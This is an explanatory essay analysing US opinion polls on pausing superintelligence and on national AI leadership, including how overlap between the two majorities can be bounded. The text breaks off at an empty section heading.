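# Why majorities support both pausing superintelligence and national leadership in AI

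## The three findings that seem to conflict

Regular US polls on artificial intelligence (AI) have produced three findings that seem to conflict. Most Americans say nobody should build AI far more capable than humans until its developers can show it is safe. Most also say it is important for the United States to lead the world in AI. And a growing number use chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The first two positions usually belong to opposing camps in political argument. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while leaders of some companies that build the most advanced models want one so that regulation can catch up. If Trump is right, a country that halts its most ambitious AI work loses its lead to any rival that continues, so no government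 could give voters both the halt and the lead. Whether polls show that voters want both depends on what pollsters asked and which technology they asked about.

### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some pollsters call it "superhuman AI". National AI leadership means one country has more advanced AI than the others. Pollsters describe this as being "the world's leader" or having "more advanced" technology.

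A pause, a ban and a slowdown are easy to confuse. A pause halts work on a stated kind of AI until developers meet a condition, usually proof of safety. A ban has no such condition unless the survey question gives one. A slowdown lets work continue at a lower pace. The kind of AI matters as much as the policy. A company could still improve its medical software or its chatbot under a pause on superintelligence, but a slowdown of "AI" could affect every kind of AI.

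### How to read a poll figure

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what the whole population thinks. The margin of error measures how far the result is likely to be off because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of 2,000 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. If such a poll finds 64%, the true share is probably between about 62% and 66%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true share in 95 out of 100 samples.

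Pollsters also weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting adds uncertainty, so pollsters who account for it report a larger margin of error. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for a sample of 2,140 adults, while the simple formula gives 2.1. The margin of error doesn't cover errors caused by question wording.

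Most of these surveys draw on panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer questions. A probability panel recruits its members by random sampling. Labow's figures come from one of these, the AmeriSpeak Panel run by NORC at the University of Chicago. An opt-in panel takes volunteers, which is how the polling company YouGov (2026) describes its own panel. Volunteers can differ from everyone else in ways that weighting by age or education does not correct. For example, people who like answering surveys online may also be more at ease with technology, which could skew results on AI questions.

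### Opposition to building superintelligence now

The most direct evidence on superintelligence comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes all respondents as randomly selected but does not state what kind of panel it used. The reported margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample, with no visible allowance for weighting, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

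Before answering, respondents read a description of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned scientific discoveries beyond human reach and AI that designs better AI. Respondents also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Most people who encounter the subject in a news story or an election campaign will not have just read about the stakes, as these respondents had.

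One question asked how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, with options ranging from never building it to building it as quickly as possible. Sixty-four percent gave one of two cautious answers. Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who said developers should go ahead only once it is proven safe and controllable. The 64% therefore combines supporters of a ban with supporters of a pause, as defined above. Neither group is a majority alone, but they agree that nobody should build superhuman AI now. Another 16% favoured going ahead under normal business processes or faster, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% want development "as quickly as possible".

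A separate question asked respondents to rate several approaches to "advanced AI" on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe drew 64% support, which matches the figure from the question about superhuman AI only by coincidence. That question made respondents choose one position, while this one let them support as many approaches as they liked. Since 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, many respondents must have backed both that and an immediate pause. The two questions also cover different systems, because Bryson Gillette uses "advanced AI" for both expert-level and superhuman systems. A news report that quotes "64%" from this poll may refer to either result.

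A second polling firm, using different wording, also found that roughly two-thirds of respondents supported a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed from 30 July to 4 August 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. Verasight's condition for lifting the pause was stronger regulation, not proof of safety. Its question also presented the pause as a proposal from "some experts", which may have made it more attractive.

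Labow's figures concern the pace of AI in general and come from a survey the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. These are judgements about speed, not policy, so someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose every proposal to halt it.

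### Support for American leadership

In 2025 the polling company Gallup surveyed US adults together with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way.

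Gallup also asked the same respondents about rules. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Most respondents therefore accepted slower progress, but Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind, and keeping rules on data security is a much smaller step than halting superintelligence.

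*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 members of RAND's American Life Panel. Respondents rated the importance of American world leadership in developing and using AI on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. Another 13% chose 5, and 15% chose a lower number. Respondents also rated how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, and their answers were almost the same, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or more.

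In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. Concern about China varied little with familiarity. RAND interprets this to mean that many people value American leadership because they see opportunity in the technology, and that their worry about China comes from a wider sense of rivalry. That is plausible, but a correlation in one survey cannot prove it.

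The most recent detailed figures come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. Pew asked how important, if at all, it is for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) splits the 43% into 22% who said "extremely" and 21% who said "very".

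The gap between Gallup's 79% and Pew's 43% more likely reflects which answers each figure counts than a collapse in enthusiasm for leadership within a year. Gallup's figure includes everyone who called leadership important, without separating degrees, while Pew's covers only those who answered "extremely" or "very" important. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group brings its total to 77%. In RAND's data, about 44% of respondents chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%. The scales differ, so the match is rough, but the three surveys are consistent with a public in which about three-quarters attach some importance to American leadership and somewhat more than four in ten attach a great deal. Leadership has majority support only when people who find it "somewhat important" are included. Such people could consistently give it up for safety, so the conflict with a pause is milder than it appears from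 the headlines.

Finally, AI use keeps rising. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports more chatbot users, even as views of AI lean negative.

### Both views inside one survey

Caution and competitiveness also appear together within single surveys, so differences between pollsters, samples and dates don't fully explain the apparent conflict.

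YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "Very few" want AI stopped completely, and the most common preference is to slow it down. Most also think that the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. CBS News suggests that the perceived need to compete and hopes for medical and scientific discoveries explain why so few want a complete stop.

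The small number who want a stop does not contradict the FLI poll, because CBS News' finding is about AI altogether, while FLI's is about superhuman AI. The wish to slow down is harder to reconcile with the wish to go faster than China, because both concern the speed of the same broad technology. The United States could do both if China were moving even more slowly or slowed down too. Few Americans believe that their country has a comfortable lead. In Pew's June survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% were not sure.

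Other surveys contain the same mixture. In the FLI poll, 64% opposed building superhuman AI for now, but 59% rated "competing with other countries" a good reason to develop it. That item asked people only to judge the reason, and someone can think a reason is good but outweighed by others. In its June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and only 9% felt more excited than concerned, although three-quarters of the sample gave American leadership at least some importance.

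The AP-NORC survey of September 2026 asked about several possible government priorities side by side. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as the Los Angeles Times reported, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Many more people strongly backed control than competition, but respondents could call every item important, so the figures do not show what they would give up. The figures are also consistent with Pew's 43%, since both organisations counted only "extremely" and "very" important.

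### Two organisations, two publics

RAND published its survey on 15 October 2025, and FLI published its own four days later. Each survey had a sample of 2,000 American adults, and each organisation concluded that the public supported the policy it was writing about.

RAND compared its results with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for global dominance in AI. It asked whether Americans share the view that AI is a "must-win domain of strategic competition" and answered with "a resounding yes", adding that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. The Future of Life Institute saw in its own figures a "clear disconnect" between what the public wants and the aims of the leading AI companies, which it describes as racing. It concluded that policymakers and industry have a "clear mandate" to advance cautiously.

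Both conclusions go beyond what the survey answers support. RAND asked how important leadership is, but people can rate a goal as important without making it a top priority. When AP-NORC asked about competition with China alongside other goals, it came well behind human control, though that survey was almost a year and a half later and used different wording. RAND's two leadership questions also didn't mention risk or what downsides leadership might have. Similarly, FLI asked about support for a pause without mentioning a downside such as losing ground to China. FLI also bases its "mandate" on the combined share of people who want a ban, a pause or regulated development, and these groups would disagree about what a law should say.

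Some of the organisations behind these polls have causes to promote. FLI, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Bryson Gillette poll, though neither FLI's article nor the pollster's report names who paid for it. Gallup partnered with SCSP, whose cause is competitiveness, and Vigers and Lall do not say how the two divided the cost. RAND states that it initiated its own work and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The YouGov survey was a media poll for CBS News, Pew used its own panel for its own research programme, and AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press and NORC. A sponsor with a cause can influence which questions a pollster asks and which answers reach the headline, but that does not necessarily make the numbers wrong. Some of the results are unhelpful to the organisations involved. In the survey SCSP took part in, 80% accepted slower AI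 development in exchange for safety rules, and the FLI poll found that a majority saw competition between countries as a good reason to build superhuman AI.

### Possible explanations

The majorities contradict each other only if the same people want both a halt and a lead in the same technology, at the same time, whatever other countries do. Some possible explanations are that one of these conditions doesn't hold, and others are that people's answers may not show what they want. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

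- Different people may make up much of each majority, so that fewer individuals hold both views than the headline figures suggest.
- People may have different objects in mind. They may want a halt to superintelligence and leadership in the AI that serves industry, defence and medicine, and the chatbot on their phone may be something else again.
- The format of the questions may create some of the agreement. Many of these polls use agree-style items, which present one statement or policy and ask for support, and some respondents say yes to whatever the statement is.
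- People may want both safety and leadership as long as neither costs anything, and reveal an order of priority only when a question makes them choose.
- Support for a pause may depend on what rival countries do. A person who favours a halt that China joins may oppose one that the United States undertakes alone.
- The views may be weak. Many respondents may have given superintelligence little thought before a pollster asked, and their answers may change with the next question or the next argument they hear.

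## How many people hold both views

Two majorities need not consist of the same people, so the separate percentages for each view give only a range for how many people hold both. If six in ten adults hold one view and six in ten hold another, the share who hold both could be anywhere from two in ten to six in ten.

### The smallest possible overlap

The same respondents answered both questions in Gallup's survey with SCSP, so its results can be used to calculate the minimum share who hold both views. Out of every 100 respondents, 80 would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules, and 79 think American leadership in AI is important. Even if all 20 who did not choose the rules think American leadership is important, the other 59 who think so must be among the 80 who did. At least 59% of respondents therefore hold both views.

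The same reasoning works for any two views. If a share *a* of a population holds one view and a share *b* holds the other, then 100% − *a* do not hold the first. At most that many holders of the second view can be outside the first group, so the rest must be inside it:

overlap ≥ *a* + *b* − 100%

This minimum is the overlap bound. It is zero when the two shares add up to less than 100%, because the groups could be entirely separate. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares, because everyone who holds both views must hold the less common one. For Gallup's figures, that maximum is 79%.

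If people who hold one view are as likely as anyone else to hold the other, the overlap would be *a* × *b*, which falls between these limits. For Gallup's figures, that is 63%. The overlap bound does not depend on this assumption, which may be false.

In Vigers and Lall's Gallup survey, 85% of respondents agreed that a global AI competition is already under way, so 15% did not. Subtracting that 15% from the 59% leaves at least 44% who want the rules, want the United States ahead and believe that the competition has begun. A belief that nobody else is racing therefore can't explain why most of the people who hold both views accept slower progress.

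The FLI poll concerns a halt instead of safety rules. In Bryson Gillette's results, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI yet, or ever, and 59% of the same respondents rated competition with other countries a good reason to build it, so at least 23% must have given both answers. If sampling error made both shares 2.2 points too high, that minimum would fall to about 19%. The 64% combines supporters of a ban with supporters of a pause, and neither group alone is large enough to guarantee any overlap with the 59%.

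Bryson Gillette also split respondents by how many of 16 questions about current AI capabilities they answered correctly. Among the 24% of respondents with high scores, 72% opposed building superhuman AI for now and 65% called competition a good reason to build it, so at least 37% held both views. Holding both views is therefore not confined to people who know little about AI. The minimum is 22% for people with moderate scores and 2% for the 15% of respondents with low scores, though the true overlap among low scorers could be as high as 49%.

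### Which answers count as wanting to lead

People can call competition a good reason to build something without wanting their country to lead. Pew asked about leadership directly, and 43% of respondents called it extremely or very important. Combined with FLI's 64%, that gives a minimum overlap of only 7%.

This calculation combines two samples interviewed almost nine months apart, so it does not describe any actual group of respondents. It holds for the American public only if both figures were accurate and opinion on each question did not change between the surveys. The bound is only 7%, so a change of a few points on either question could bring it to zero.

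The result depends much more on which of Pew's answers are counted. The table shows the overlap for each way of counting them and, for comparison, the overlap in the two surveys in which the same people were asked both questions.

| Cautious view | Competitive view | Same respondents? | Minimum overlap | If the views are unrelated | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 80% (Vigers and Lall) | Important for the US to have more advanced AI, 79% | Yes | 59% | 63% | 79% |
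| Do not build superhuman AI yet, or ever, 64% (Bryson Gillette) | Competition is a good reason to build it, 59% | Yes | 23% | 38% | 59% |
| Same 64% | US leadership at least somewhat important, 77% (Pew Research Center) | No | 41% | 49% | 64% |
| Same 64% | US leadership extremely or very important, 43% | No | 7% | 28% | 43% |
| Same 64% | US leadership extremely important, 22% | No | 0% | 14% | 22% |

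About four in ten adults or more support a pause on superintelligence and also consider national leadership in AI at least somewhat important. If only people who consider leadership extremely important count as wanting to lead, possibly nobody holds both views.

An overlap as small as 7% is possible but unlikely, because opinion would have to split almost perfectly into two camps. Everyone outside FLI's cautious 64%, including people who were unsure about superhuman AI, would have to call American leadership extremely or very important, and only about one in nine of the cautious could agree. The true overlap is probably well above 7%, though how far above depends on whether the two views attract different kinds of people.

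### Who holds each view

Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, more Democrats than Republicans said AI in the United States is developing too quickly (76% compared with 54%).

Party gaps of about 20 points are clearly too small, on their own, to divide the public into a cautious camp and a competitive one. Among people in Pew's sample who chose a party, 48% were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 52% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. If the two views are unrelated within each party, about 29% of Republicans (54% × 54%) and 26% of Democrats (34% × 76%) attach great importance to leadership and also think AI is moving too fast. The combined figure is about 27%, and ignoring party raises it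 by only one point. The calculation is rough because it combines two surveys that may have counted independents differently.

If the two surveys describe the same public, at least 8% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats must hold both views. Including people who find leadership somewhat important raises these minimums to 40% and 45%. Democrats care less about leadership than Republicans do, but 69% of them give it at least some importance.

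The gap between the parties on AI's pace varies between surveys. A YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist that ended on 1 June found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much smaller than the 22 points AP-NORC found. Trump's resistance to a slowdown may have divided the parties more sharply over the summer, but the two polls also used different panels and somewhat different wording.

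Age divides opinion on American leadership in AI even more than party does. In Pew's survey, 26% of adults under 30 call it extremely or very important, compared with 37% of those aged 30–49, 51% of those aged 50–64 and 56% of those 65 and over. Among adults under 30, 36% say it is not too important or not at all important, compared with 11% of the oldest group.

Surveys differ on which age group is more cautious. In an AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 said AI is developing too fast, compared with 60% of those 60 and over, according to Pointer (2026) in the Epoch Times article *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. In the FLI poll, by contrast, people who opposed building superhuman AI for now were older than average, with 45% aged 55 or over. The much smaller group who favoured going ahead was younger than average, with 39% aged 18–34. YouGov's results also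 point to more caution among older people, since 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI development was about right, compared with 18% of those 45 and over.

Fox News polls differ on which age group is more cautious about AI. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI is moving too fast. But *Voters say go slow on AI development*, on a December 2025 poll, reports more support for caution among the under-30s. In that poll, voters chose between developing AI carefully and advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Older voters care more about national leadership in AI, so mentioning China could make them choose speed even if AI worries them more.

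That can't explain AP-NORC's result, because its question about pace did not mention a rival. Growing worry among young people may be part of the reason. In the December poll, the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with seven points among all voters. AP-NORC conducted its interviews nine months after that poll. But the surveys also used different age brackets and asked about different technology, and the margin of error is wider for a single age group than for the full sample.

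The disagreement about age affects estimates of how many people hold both views. If older people are both more cautious and more attached to American leadership, many of them probably hold both views. If caution is more common among the young, the overlap is smaller. Pew's and AP-NORC's figures for people under 30 add up to only 96%, so in that age group the people who attach great importance to leadership and those who think AI is moving too fast might not overlap at all.

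The differences by gender are more consistent. Pew found that 50% of men and 36% of women attach great importance to leadership. Women made up 55% of FLI's cautious group, while men made up 66% of those who favoured going ahead with superhuman AI. Those who want a halt and those who want a lead are therefore partly different people, but 45% of the cautious group were men, so the two groups are not separate camps.

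### The missing cross-tabulation

A cross-tabulation, which sorts respondents by their answers to two questions at once, would replace these estimates with a count. Pollsters can produce one from any survey that asked both questions, but none of the surveys discussed here has a published cross-tabulation of support for a pause and views on the importance of national leadership.

Pollsters usually break down their results by who the respondents are. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, breaks down answers by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age, but not by answers to other opinion questions. Gallup did compare answers to two opinion questions, and found that 30% of those who wanted to maintain safety rules trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 56% of those who preferred the fastest possible development. Vigers and Lall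 do not give this breakdown for the leadership question.

For the FLI poll, a cross-tabulation would have four cells. The totals for each question are already known, so the number in any one cell determines the other three. These are the possibilities:

| Respondents | Smallest possible overlap | Views unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose building superhuman AI for now and call competition a good reason to build it | 23% | 38% | 59% |
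| Oppose building it for now only | 41% | 26% | 5% |
| Call competition a good reason only | 36% | 21% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 15% | 36% |

If the overlap is as small as possible, everyone who does not oppose superhuman AI finds the argument from competition convincing, and most people who oppose it do not. The dispute would then be mainly between two groups of citizens. If the overlap is as large as possible, more than nine in ten opponents of building superhuman AI accept that competition is a good reason to build it but still oppose building it. The explanation would then have to be how individuals weigh competition against their objections, or how they understood the questions.

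The real figure may be somewhat below 38%, because people who want to build superhuman AI are presumably more willing to accept reasons for building it. If some respondents tend to answer every item favourably, that would push the figure up, so even a full cross-tabulation could overstate how many people firmly hold both views.

AP-NORC's September survey could provide a similar count for AI in general, because the same respondents judged the pace of AI and rated the importance of competing with countries such as China. The Los Angeles Times reported that slightly fewer than half called this competition extremely or very important. The share of all adults who hold that view and are also among the 64% who think AI is moving too fast could be anywhere from roughly 10% to almost half. Labow lists public use files for the survey, which outside researchers could use to calculate the exact share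 in AP-NORC's sample.

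## Superintelligence and national AI strength as separate objects

Questions about pausing superintelligence and about national leadership in AI may concern different technologies. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence can still want American companies to make the best medical software, the armed forces to have the best drones and American factories to produce the best chips. None of these requires superintelligence. If people understand the questions this way, the two majorities could consist of exactly the same people without any of them contradicting themselves.

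If people distinguish superintelligence from AI in general, their answers should depend on which one they are asked about. Support for a halt should be highest for superintelligence, lower for less extreme systems, and lowest for AI as a whole. Support for national leadership should be weaker for superintelligence than for "AI".

### Expert-level and superhuman AI compared

In the FLI poll, Bryson Gillette asked the same respondents matching questions about expert-level AI and superhuman AI, so the answers can be compared directly. Respondents read that expert-level AI could run a scientific project from start to finish without human guidance, diagnose illness as well as a specialist doctor, carry out a multi-year business plan and draft binding contracts. Superhuman AI, they read, would exceed all of this and could outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war. The description of superhuman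 AI also used stronger language, with critics warning of "extreme" rather than "significant" risks and the promised benefits described as "enormous" rather than "many".

| Response | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Go ahead under normal business processes or faster | 17% | 16% |
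| "Competing with other countries" is a good reason to build it | 60% | 59% |
| "Competing with other countries" is a bad reason to build it | 17% | 19% |

Caution was seven points lower for expert-level AI than for superhuman AI. The drop is in the expected direction but small, and the share who wanted to go ahead was only one point higher. Most of the 64% who opposed building superhuman AI for now felt the same about expert-level AI. The 18% of this group who were ambiguous about expert-level AI or favoured going ahead with it, about 12% of all adults, clearly distinguished between the two.

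People who knew more about current AI may have been more likely to distinguish between expert-level and superhuman AI. For respondents with high knowledge scores, Bryson Gillette gives the cautious share as 71% on expert-level AI and 72% on superhuman AI. The 71% is probably a misprint for 61%, because it makes the group's three expert-level categories add up to 109%. Using 61% would bring the total to 99% and would also fit the overall result of 57%. If so, caution rose by 11 points between the two technologies among high scorers, compared with six points among moderate scorers and four among low scorers.

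However, the two descriptions being compared differ only a little. A machine that can do the work of a doctor, a lawyer and a scientist without supervision is very different from the software most people use, so many respondents may have found both descriptions alarming without wanting to halt ordinary AI.

### From superintelligence to AI as a whole

Support for a halt seems to be much lower when the question covers all AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Yet only 22% wanted a ban on new AI research now, while 35% called such a ban a bad idea. Around half were open to a ban at some point. About a third wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, and another third wanted to keep the same pace. The research firm Public First published these results in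 May 2024, more than two years ago.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys from that year, concluded that most people supported pausing some AI development but not banning AI. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, very few people wanted AI stopped completely.

The questions in these comparisons differ in more than the technology they cover. Public First asked about banning research and let respondents say that a ban might be needed later, while FLI asked whether and when developers should build a system. Some of the gap between FLI's 64% and Public First's 22% must come from those differences, and some may come from the roughly 16 months between the surveys.

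Public support can depend more on the policy proposed than on the technology it covers. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, found 63% support for banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than humans. Support for government regulation that slows AI development in general was higher, at 71%. People seem willing to slow a wide range of AI but want to halt only the most extreme kind. This interpretation is uncertain, because support for a temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's systems ranged from 21% to 63% in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), depending on the alternative offered.

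Opposition to superintelligence itself goes back at least to 2023. That September, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulating superintelligence. In the survey, 63% agreed that regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. It also describes the question as being about "delaying" superintelligence, a much weaker aim than preventing it. Vox, which first reported the result, treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, though many people use AGI for systems that only match human abilities.

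That 63% is almost identical to FLI's 64% two years later, but opinion may still have changed, because the questions offered different choices. FLI's respondents could choose to wait for proof of safety, and only 30% said nobody should ever build superhuman AI. Some of the voters who agreed with prevention in 2023 might have chosen to wait if given that option.

Many people may see superintelligence as separate from the AI race because they do not know that the leading AI companies want to build it. Dupont and colleagues found that 44% of Americans were unaware of this goal. These people could support American AI companies and oppose superintelligence without noticing any tension. Fewer people may be unaware now, since Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. FLI's respondents had just read that companies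 including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, so ignorance of the companies' plans can't explain their answers.

### Competition as a reason to build

The evidence on leadership fits the explanation less well. If people wanted their country to lead only in less extreme AI, they should have rated competition a weaker reason to build superhuman AI than to build expert-level AI. The FLI poll found almost no difference, with 59% calling it a good reason for superhuman AI and 60% for expert-level AI. The figures were also close among people with high knowledge scores (65% and 66%) and moderate scores (58% and 57%). The gap was larger only among the small group with low scores (53% and 58%).

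Competition was the only benefit worded identically on the lists of reasons to build expert-level and superhuman AI. It ranked sixth of seven for expert-level AI, far behind curing diseases at 83%, but third of six for superhuman AI. Most people evidently did not think rivalry between countries stops mattering once AI becomes superhuman.

The match could have other explanations. Respondents rated expert-level AI first, and some may have repeated their answer when the same phrase came up again. Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. Superhuman AI would be more dangerous to build, but a system that can outmanoeuvre a human army would also give its owner a greater advantage.

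People can also call something a good reason without wanting to act on it, so FLI's ratings show which arguments respondents find respectable, but not how they weigh them. Between 53% and 67% rated each of the six benefits of superhuman AI a good reason to build it, and between 61% and 66% rated each of the six risks a good reason not to. Potential human extinction was a good reason not to build it for 66%, so at least 25% of respondents must have accepted both that argument and the argument from competition. Among people with high knowledge scores, the minimum is 44%.

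A better test would be to ask one random half of a sample how important it is to lead in AI and the other half how important it is to lead in superintelligence. None of the polls discussed here used this design, but a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute comes closest. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI".

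That result suggests that the appeal of being first has limits when the technology is extremely powerful. But respondents had to weigh being first against another goal, and the careful approach included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone who cared mainly about beating foreign rivals could have chosen the careful approach for that reason.

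### What people picture when a question says "AI"

Gallup and Pew asked about leadership in "AI" without saying which kind. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults to write down the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (including films such as *The Terminator*), 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. No other category had more than 4%.

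Most people therefore seem to start from products that already exist. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that 10% of the metaphors people used for AI compared it to a tool and 9% to a search engine, though another 10% compared it to a powerful brain. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered ten options, 20% of Americans chose robotic automation systems and 13% chose tools that generate text. People aged 45 and over were most likely to think of robotics.

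People raise more worries about advanced AI when they answer at length, but they still mention everyday uses more often. In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 adults what they would like to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Sixty-three percent talked about everyday uses and 20% about long-term threats to humanity. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI system and did not represent the whole population.

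RAND's leadership question covered both developing and using AI, which may have led people to think of existing products. RAND also found a link between support for American leadership and familiarity with existing AI products, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars.

But the first thing people associate with AI may not be what they think of when a question mentions other countries. Dupont and colleagues asked people to explain why they thought the United States should stay at the technological frontier, or why they thought it should develop AI responsibly even if other countries took the lead. Public First's report includes 16 explanations from each side. Those who wanted to stay at the frontier wrote about cyberattacks, new products, military strength and national standing, and one did not want "China ahead in anything". None mentioned AI smarter than humans. Three people on the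 other side mentioned robots taking over, AI running "amok" or *The Terminator*. Public First chose which explanations to print, so we can't tell from them how common each view is, but they fit the idea that people think of different technologies when they consider leadership and when they consider the dangers of AI.

People disagree even about what "as smart as a human" means. In the same report, 28% of Americans thought such an AI already existed, while more than 40% thought an AI would have to feel emotions to qualify. People in the first group may see superintelligence as the next version of a familiar product, while those in the second may think of a conscious machine. FLI reduced this problem by giving respondents a definition, but most polls on leadership don't define AI.

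### Whether a country can lead without superintelligence

Even if people have two technologies in mind, a government may not be able to separate them. President Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", as Pew Research Center (2026) notes. The Future of Life Institute writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have said openly that they are "racing" to expert-level or superhuman AI. If the most powerful systems are steps towards superintelligence, a country that stops short of it may have to give up the lead Trump calls for.

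One reply is that a country can lead in AI without having the most powerful model. In his foreword to Public First's report, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, divides AI leadership into two tasks. One is to stay at the frontier of development, which takes skills, chips and data centres as well as models. The other is to lead in using AI across the economy, education and government. A pause on superintelligence would restrict only the most advanced models and leave the rest of these two tasks largely unaffected.

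A country can also protect its lead by keeping technology away from rivals. Pew notes that former President Joe Biden wanted to prevent adversaries such as China from using AI for cyberattacks or military purposes. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% of likely voters prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" over giving developers freedom to innovate, which 17% preferred. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, so at least 53% gave both answers. Sixty-four percent supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, so at least 46% supported those restrictions and also agreed that companies should wait to build smarter-than-human AI.

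These voters may have been asking for two compatible things. The United States could restrict exports of advanced chips, improve its military and medical software, and still forbid its companies to build superintelligence. How long these policies would preserve its lead depends on what rivals build. If another country built superhuman AI of the kind FLI described, American advantages in chips and applications might matter little.

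## Using chatbots while wanting limits on AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly show chatbot use growing while trust stays low and opinion of AI gets worse. This suggests that people can use AI without approving of how companies develop it, so growing use does not necessarily weaken support for limits such as a pause. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports high concern and a desire for lawmakers to rein in AI, alongside regular use for questions about health and budgeting.

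### Trends in use and trust

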